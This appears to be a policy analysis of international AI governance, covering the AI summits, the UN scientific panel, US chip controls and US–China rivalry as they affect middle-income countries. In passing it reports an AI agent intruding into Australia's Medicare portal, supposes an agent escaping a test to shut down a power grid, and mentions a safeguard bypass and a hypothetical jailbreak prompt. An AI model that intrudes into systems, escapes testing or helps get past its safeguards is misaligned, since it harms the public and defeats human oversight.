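Four explanations are worth testing: the number of countries, the change of government in Washington, the influence of industry and the hosts' own agendas.

The number of signatories alone can't explain why the summit texts became vaguer. A larger group might agree only on vaguer language, because each new member can object to something, and neither of the two texts with more than fifty signatories, from Paris and New Delhi, mentions catastrophic harm. But the Seoul leaders' text, which had the fewest signatories, doesn't mention it either. The larger group of ministers at Seoul wrote the stronger text, and the participants at Bletchley, including China, India and Brazil, agreed to language on catastrophic harm. Paris and New Delhi also differed from the earlier summits in their hosts and dates.

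The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations under Joe Biden. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, spoke of AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation. The US then refused to sign the Paris statement. In June 2025 it turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on innovation and national security. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

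This explains the New Delhi summit better than the Paris one. A host that wanted American support in 2026 had to avoid anything that looked like international control, and India got that support. In Paris, the signatories left severe risks out of the text, and the United States still didn't sign. France may have softened the text in the hope that it would.

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, complaining that the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't do enough about AI's effects on national security. It did not want tougher language on every kind of harm, however. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A country can therefore drop the word "safety" and still test for catastrophic misuse. The New Delhi declaration also dropped the word, but it did not name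 any such danger.

The summits have become places to announce investment. The New Delhi summit had more than 300 exhibitors and brought announcements of over $200 billion in AI investment, and chief executives had their own round table with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. A government courting investors has a reason not to dwell on disasters, and the declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" would also suit the companies. This suggests a shared interest, but it isn't evidence that companies wrote the text. Many of the same companies had accepted the Seoul safety commitments less than two years earlier.

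At the Paris summit, France broadened the agenda to jobs, energy and the public interest. India went further when it hosted, and Singh and colleagues describe it as moving deliberately beyond the debate on frontier safety. The agenda therefore began to move away from frontier safety before a middle-income country had hosted a summit, although India had co-chaired the one in Paris, as ThePrint reports.

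Even so, India may not have wanted to remove the word "safety" altogether. One of the summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the declaration became "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, and the declaration has a Trusted AI Commons with much the same purpose. The language evidently changed during drafting, most likely because India wanted the United States to sign, though no public record of the negotiations proves this.

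The best explanation combines two of these causes: the hosts chose what the summits were about, and by 2026 the US government limited how much participants could say about risk. Kenya and Indonesia accepted the result, but there is little reason to think they caused it.

People at the New Delhi summit discussed the most extreme risks, although the declaration did not. At an event run by the group AI Safety Connect, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence and called for a slowdown. He argued that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the countries leading in AI, according to Digital Watch. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that developers and governments should occasionally slow down or pause to test and audit systems. He gave priority to coordinated transparency and incident reporting,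 and wanted more information shared about failures and near misses. By then, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the Hiroshima process.

### Where middle-income countries were missing

Some good evidence supports the claim that early AI diplomacy lacked legitimacy. At Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. The same group later signed the Seoul leaders' text. None of the ten was a middle-income country, and China was also absent. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria therefore helped identify the danger at Bletchley but had no part in the agreement on testing.

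The same thing happened in Seoul. The leaders added an annex on the science of AI safety, with plans for a network. Possible steps included sharing information about models, creating joint tests and monitoring safety incidents. The ministers' text, which India and Kenya did sign, included a plan to share good practice and test data "as appropriate". Kenya later joined the network that grew out of the annex. Digital Watch reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the New Delhi summit that Global South countries had been structurally excluded from safety conversations, and called the launch of the Global South network "timely but also late".

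It is less clear how much protection the smaller group gave its members. Australia signed the Seoul annex and has belonged to the network from the beginning, but when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, the government didn't hear about it for 84 days. The annex covered cooperation between governments and did not require companies to report. Kenya and India have missed out on contacts and expertise, but nobody has built a working warning system that they could have joined.

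Schwab and colleagues summarise work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026), who document how international AI governance marginalises the priorities of the Global Majority (the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, who make up most of humanity). Okolo and Raji think national and regional strategies are the most practical way to counter this.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a good test of who shapes international AI rules because it is a binding treaty. Besides the Council's own European members, eleven states helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American, including Mexico, and the others included the United States, Canada and Japan. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. India, Indonesia,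 Kenya and Nigeria can ask to join the treaty, but they had no say in what it requires.

A European organisation will have mostly European negotiators, so the absence of African countries doesn't prove that anyone meant to exclude them. Their absence also matters less for frontier risk than for other subjects, because the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. An African delegation might have improved the convention's protections against discrimination, but would have had little chance of adding a rule on dangerous models.

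The national or regional strategies that Okolo and Raji propose can ensure that Kenyan priorities shape Kenyan policy, but few of the national rules written so far place any duty on frontier developers. The companies and a few governments still decide how to test frontier models. The New Delhi summit gave middle-income countries more influence over what the summits discuss, but very little over those decisions.

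### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has a broader membership than the early summits did. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms. No more than two can share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines holds that position.

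The members come from every region and include Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's Guidelines. They must produce a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. Governments don't approve the report line by line the way they do summaries from the UN's climate panel.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the forty members of the UN's independent AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. Nine days later the United States supported the New Delhi declaration. The US government was evidently willing to sign a broad text that imposed no obligations on it, but not to support an independent body that might reach inconvenient conclusions.

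The panel's preliminary report, published in July, is much franker than the declaration. The panel warned about loss of control and biological weapons as well as AI's weak performance in African languages. Its experts came from a far wider range of countries than Bletchley's participants, and they described the danger in more detail than the Bletchley governments had. For the dispute over broader participation, this is evidence that including the Global South doesn't require leaving out catastrophic risk.

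The panel's experts had an advantage over diplomats because no government had to accept their findings. A minister can agree that methods for controlling AI are unreliable and still do nothing. But the panel gives Kenya or Indonesia an authoritative source that neither an American company nor a rival government wrote. A regulator in Nairobi could cite it to justify asking a developer how it would stop a misbehaving AI agent.

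Governments are supposed to take up such findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda set by the General Assembly includes safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, gaps in AI capacity, human rights, open-source models and compatibility between national rules. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments don't negotiate a binding text.

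That format leaves little room for detailed work on any one danger. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about sixteen hours. Most members also have other priorities. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has long pressed for finance, skills and access to technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI for sustainable development and a Chinese-led one on building AI capacity, both without a vote. In New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres similarly called for a global AI fund of $3 billion.

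The Dialogue could still be useful for small requests that many governments share. A duty to warn a country when an AI agent enters its systems is a good candidate, because India and Australia have both had such intrusions and the request wouldn't divide rich countries from poor ones. The co-chairs' summary can't create this duty, but it could record wide support for it.

The next two summits offer another opportunity. Switzerland will host the first in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the second in 2028. Ministers in Seoul planned to agree on shared thresholds, but these still don't exist. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria all signed that plan. These five could ask Switzerland to put the plan back on the agenda, with the UN panel's findings as a starting point. They would need to persuade China and Brazil, which didn't sign in Seoul, as well as the United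 States, which did.

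## How US–China rivalry limits and widens their choices

Any shared threshold for dangerous models would need agreement from both the United States and China. Both countries are looking for partners and customers for their AI, so a middle-income government can choose between two suppliers or deal with both. But this competition also makes it harder to ask either country for restraint.

### What the United States offers

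The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to cooperate on everything AI hardware needs, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. By August 2026 the group's declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *pax silica timeline* (2026). India, the Philippines, Argentina and Kazakhstan, all middle-income on the World Bank's 2025 list, have joined. Mexico and Indonesia had not joined when the group met in June.

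The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and most of its benefits are still plans. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists a training scheme with Stanford University, faster customs checks for AI goods passing through Panama, an industrial zone in the Philippines and an investment fund, but finds few tangible results. In return, members are expected to help keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the hands of "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China.

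India joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that what mattered was access to the technology and a large enough part in the value chain that "we cannot be ignored" (Ahmad, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2026). In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which describes securing AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

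The United States is also trying to sell its AI abroad. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered his government to promote complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, with help from public lenders and diplomats. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as the front end of this effort. A ministry that buys a whole package could have a working service quickly but would struggle to replace one part of it later.

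### Chip controls since November

Access to the most advanced chips is the most valuable part of the American offer, and Washington has just tightened it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a US licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Officials can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

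The rule also covers rented computing power anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them to provide such access.

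Until now, American officials had advised that renting out computing power was a service these export controls did not cover (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy American chips and rent them to Chinese customers. This was one of the few ways to profit from both sides at once, and the new rule largely prevents it.

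This table shows which countries appear in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), in early news reports on WAICO's founders, and in the chip rule.

| Country | Named as a Pax Silica member | Named as a WAICO founder | Named in the chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
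| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |

Singapore helped found Pax Silica, the US-led group, but still needs licences for chips, so membership doesn't guarantee access to them. Countries can also join both Pax Silica and its Chinese-led counterpart, as Kazakhstan has.

Malaysia and Indonesia have responded politely to the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and expected to find common ground with Washington (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in a bad case the rule would cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and offered a "technical dialogue" to keep access for legitimate commercial use (CNA's *US AI chip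 export curbs*). Brazil's government had made no public statement when The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) appeared.

Middle-income countries have reason to be careful. American officials considering a licence will look at how well a country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. They may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

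### What China offers

Xi Jinping promoted WAICO at the 2025 summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies, as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community" (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*), but not India.

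News agencies named only some of them. Those that were middle-income on the World Bank's 2025 list are:

- **Upper-middle-income:** Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, as well as China itself
- **Lower-middle-income:** Pakistan and Laos

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". That commitment and António Guterres's attendance at the signing help explain how Lula could join while insisting that no other forum can replace the UN. Xinhua's summary mentions no tests, thresholds or duty to report incidents.

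The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and offered to cooperate with the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). If 100 countries shared the places equally, each would get 50, which could make a real difference to a ministry with a dozen AI specialists but wouldn't supply a national industry. Xi had already invited BRICS members, at their 2024 summit in Kazan, to work with a new China–BRICS centre for AI development.

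Open-weight models are the most useful part of China's offer today. A company in Lagos can download one without joining WAICO or asking anyone's permission. However, Chinese officials have reportedly discussed restricting the country's best models. If they did, copies that people had already downloaded would fall behind. At the pace of progress the UN panel reports, the longest tasks those copies could handle after a year would be between an eighth and a third as long as those the newest models could handle.

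### The June 2026 cut-off

The United States has already restricted foreign nationals' access to a frontier model. Anthropic had extended Mythos access to fifteen partner countries. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

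Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), officials were worried about a way to get round the safeguards that limited Fable's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written explanation. The US action was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

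The government then placed limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but later reversed course. By late July, the British AI Security Institute was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

India had been in Pax Silica for almost four months when the order came, and its citizens lost access along with all other foreigners. When reporters asked about the order at the group's summit on 25 June, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, said the US government had been careful with its most advanced models so that friendly countries wouldn't come under attack.

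Countries still moved closer to Washington after the order. Thirty-five signed a joint statement on AI opportunity during the summit, less than two weeks after the cut-off, and India signed the San Francisco declaration in November. The cut-off had been short, and American systems were still the best available.

### How the rivalry affects safety positions

Developing countries often suspect that safety rules are a way for the leading countries to stay ahead. The November chip rule will strengthen that suspicion, because it requires licences for developers based in China but not for those based in the US, regardless of how carefully they train their models. In his July speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover it. Many governments outside the race could agree with both positions.

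Trump has the opposite suspicion. After meeting Xi in September, he was asked about slowing down and said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A sound proposal for restraint can fail unexamined if the leading country sees it as help for its rival and a poorer country sees it as a barrier to newcomers. But a safety concern can be valid even when it is convenient for some people. The weakness in Fable's safeguards, for example, may have been serious even if the American response also suited those who wanted to keep the technology in the United States.

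The June order also gives countries a reason to hide flaws they find in AI models. Suppose testers in Nairobi find a Swahili prompt that gets Fable to help attack a power grid. If they publish it, the US government might cut off foreign users again, and Kenyan companies would lose the model because of their own country's testing. South Africa was similarly penalized when other countries imposed travel bans after it reported Omicron. Testers could report the flaw privately to the developer, but they would still want a promise that their country wouldn't lose access for it.

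It is harder to show that governments avoid criticising their suppliers. India, which wants American chips and investment, took no position in September on whether American developers should slow down. But its officials also believe in rapid AI development for their own reasons, so fear of offending a supplier may not explain its silence. Lula has called American technology bosses oligarchs at the General Assembly, even though Brazil needs American chips too. The chip rule now covers Brazil, but this is weak evidence of punishment because the rule also covers Singapore, a close partner that has made no such speeches.

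The statement on AI opportunity could make open disagreement more awkward. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A country that signed and then made safety tests compulsory would have to explain why the tests weren't the strict regulation it had argued against. The statement can't be enforced, though, and the country could reasonably say that tests help people trust AI and buy more of it.

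### Have their choices changed either offer?

The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule is the best evidence that middle-income countries can influence US chip policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into tiers, letting eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely while limiting sales to India, Brazil, Indonesia and most others. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, partly because it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". So the lower-tier countries' objections mattered. But American chip companies had also lobbied hard, and Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing large deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A new rule formally repeals the old one but again requires licences for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

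The United States left India out of Pax Silica in December 2025, during a trade dispute, and admitted it two months later, after the two governments had agreed on the outline of a trade deal (Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*). The American ambassador called India a co-founder, and India's size and engineers evidently made it worth admitting. But the order of events suggests that India had to settle the trade dispute first, and it doesn't seem to have won any changes to the declaration's terms.

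Malaysia tried to earn better treatment by cooperating. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for anyone moving American AI chips through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* described this as effectively extending American export controls. Sixteen months later Malaysia was on the licence list anyway, though the permits may help Malaysian buyers get licences, since officials will take a country's own controls into account. Brazil has offered minerals in return for chips, but there is no sign yet that this has won it an exemption.

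Domestic complaints could explain the June reversal just as well as pressure from foreign customers, because the order had also cut off every American customer of two of Anthropic's best models.

China's training places and WAICO's references to the UN match what developing countries have long asked for. China wanted founding members for WAICO and had gone a year without any, so it had a reason to listen to these countries. It is plausible that they influenced China, but no public record shows that a particular country asked for a change and got it. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models, and would have those reasons whether or not Kenya used the models.

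### Would a threat to switch suppliers work?

The "swing state" argument holds that a country courted by both sides can get better terms from each by being willing to go to the other. A simple bargaining model shows when this could be true. Suppose an American package is worth 100 to a country before it pays, and the United States would gain another 20 in influence. The two sides bargain over how to share the total of 120. If each gets its fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds, the country ends up with

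60 + (a − b)/2.

Here a is what the country would get by turning to China, and b is what the United States would get in that case. If American officials don't mind losing the country, b is zero. If they fear that China would gain a partner, b is negative.

| Situation | a | b | Country gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No alternative | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A fairly good Chinese alternative | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| The same, and Washington fears the loss | 40 | −20 | 90 |
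| The same, but Washington would punish a switch | 10 | −20 | 75 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the country can gain from the Chinese offer without accepting it. The United States can shrink that gain by making a switch costly, for example with tariffs.

Middle-income countries have a real alternative to American models, because Chinese open-weight models are good and free, but US action could make them less attractive. The US government is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). An Indian IT firm that built software on a Chinese model might then lose American clients who didn't want to disclose it.

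The Chinese alternative is much weaker for chips, since American controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can make. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would be the first to run AI on Huawei's chips at national scale. A White House adviser cited the news as a warning, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. If Malaysia meant the announcement as a threat to switch, it gained nothing from it.

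The United Arab Emirates did much better than Kenya or Indonesia. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The country later secured a plan to import very large numbers of American chips. But the Emirates had cheap energy and money to invest in the United States, which Kenya and Indonesia can't match. G42 also gained by giving up Chinese suppliers, a concession that a country can make only once.

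A large country can probably get cheaper models, more training or a better place in the queue by threatening to switch to the rival power's suppliers. The threat is much less likely to get a country advanced chips that Washington wants to withhold. It could even make safety worse, because a supplier competing for a customer has a reason to attach fewer conditions and ask fewer questions.

A country could avoid this by asking both American and Chinese suppliers to report promptly when an AI agent enters a local system. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, could do so, as could Brazil and Indonesia, which are in WAICO and buy American chips. Neither supplier would lose the customer to the other by agreeing, and if only one refused, it would have to explain why its rival had accepted.

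### What the Trump–Xi talks leave for others

In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also said that the United States was not "going to be putting on brakes" and didn't want to open its technology to China. He put the American lead at one to two years, well above 80,000 Hours' estimate of six and a half months.

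Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic, thinks China mainly wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

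An incident channel could still make other countries safer. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid. Chinese leaders might think it was a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Vietnam and Indonesia would benefit without joining the channel, as many countries benefited from the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

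But the channel connects only two governments. If the same agent entered a port's computer systems in Jakarta, nothing the two leaders have announced would oblige anyone to tell Indonesia. Indonesia could wait as long for the news as Australia did after the Medicare intrusion. The two governments could fix this by warning any country whose systems were affected, which would take little effort and reveal few secrets.

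Few middle-income countries will be able to make this request in person. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico are G20 members. South Africa is too, but Trump has said he won't invite it. Kenya, Nigeria, Malaysia and Vietnam are not members.

For now, the countries outside the talks are more likely to be affected by a trade deal than by a safety agreement. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks farm trade is much easier to settle than AI and chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If Trump relaxed or tightened chip controls to extend it, conditions for Malaysian data centres could change again without anyone consulting Malaysia.

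A serious safety agreement could also exclude these countries from access to powerful models. The United States has already cut off foreigners from its strongest models once, and China has reportedly considered restrictions of its own. The two governments might therefore find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from everyone else than on slowing their own research. Fewer criminals would get hold of such models, which would help a bank in Nairobi as much as one in New York, but the Nairobi bank would also lose the free models it could have used to find its own security weaknesses.

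The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising that countries without nuclear weapons would have access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could promise that hospitals, banks and cyber agencies everywhere could use the restricted models for defensive purposes, or at least that they would quickly receive fixes for the flaws those models find. India, Brazil and Indonesia would be more likely to get that promise while the United States and China are still competing for partners than after the two have agreed on terms.
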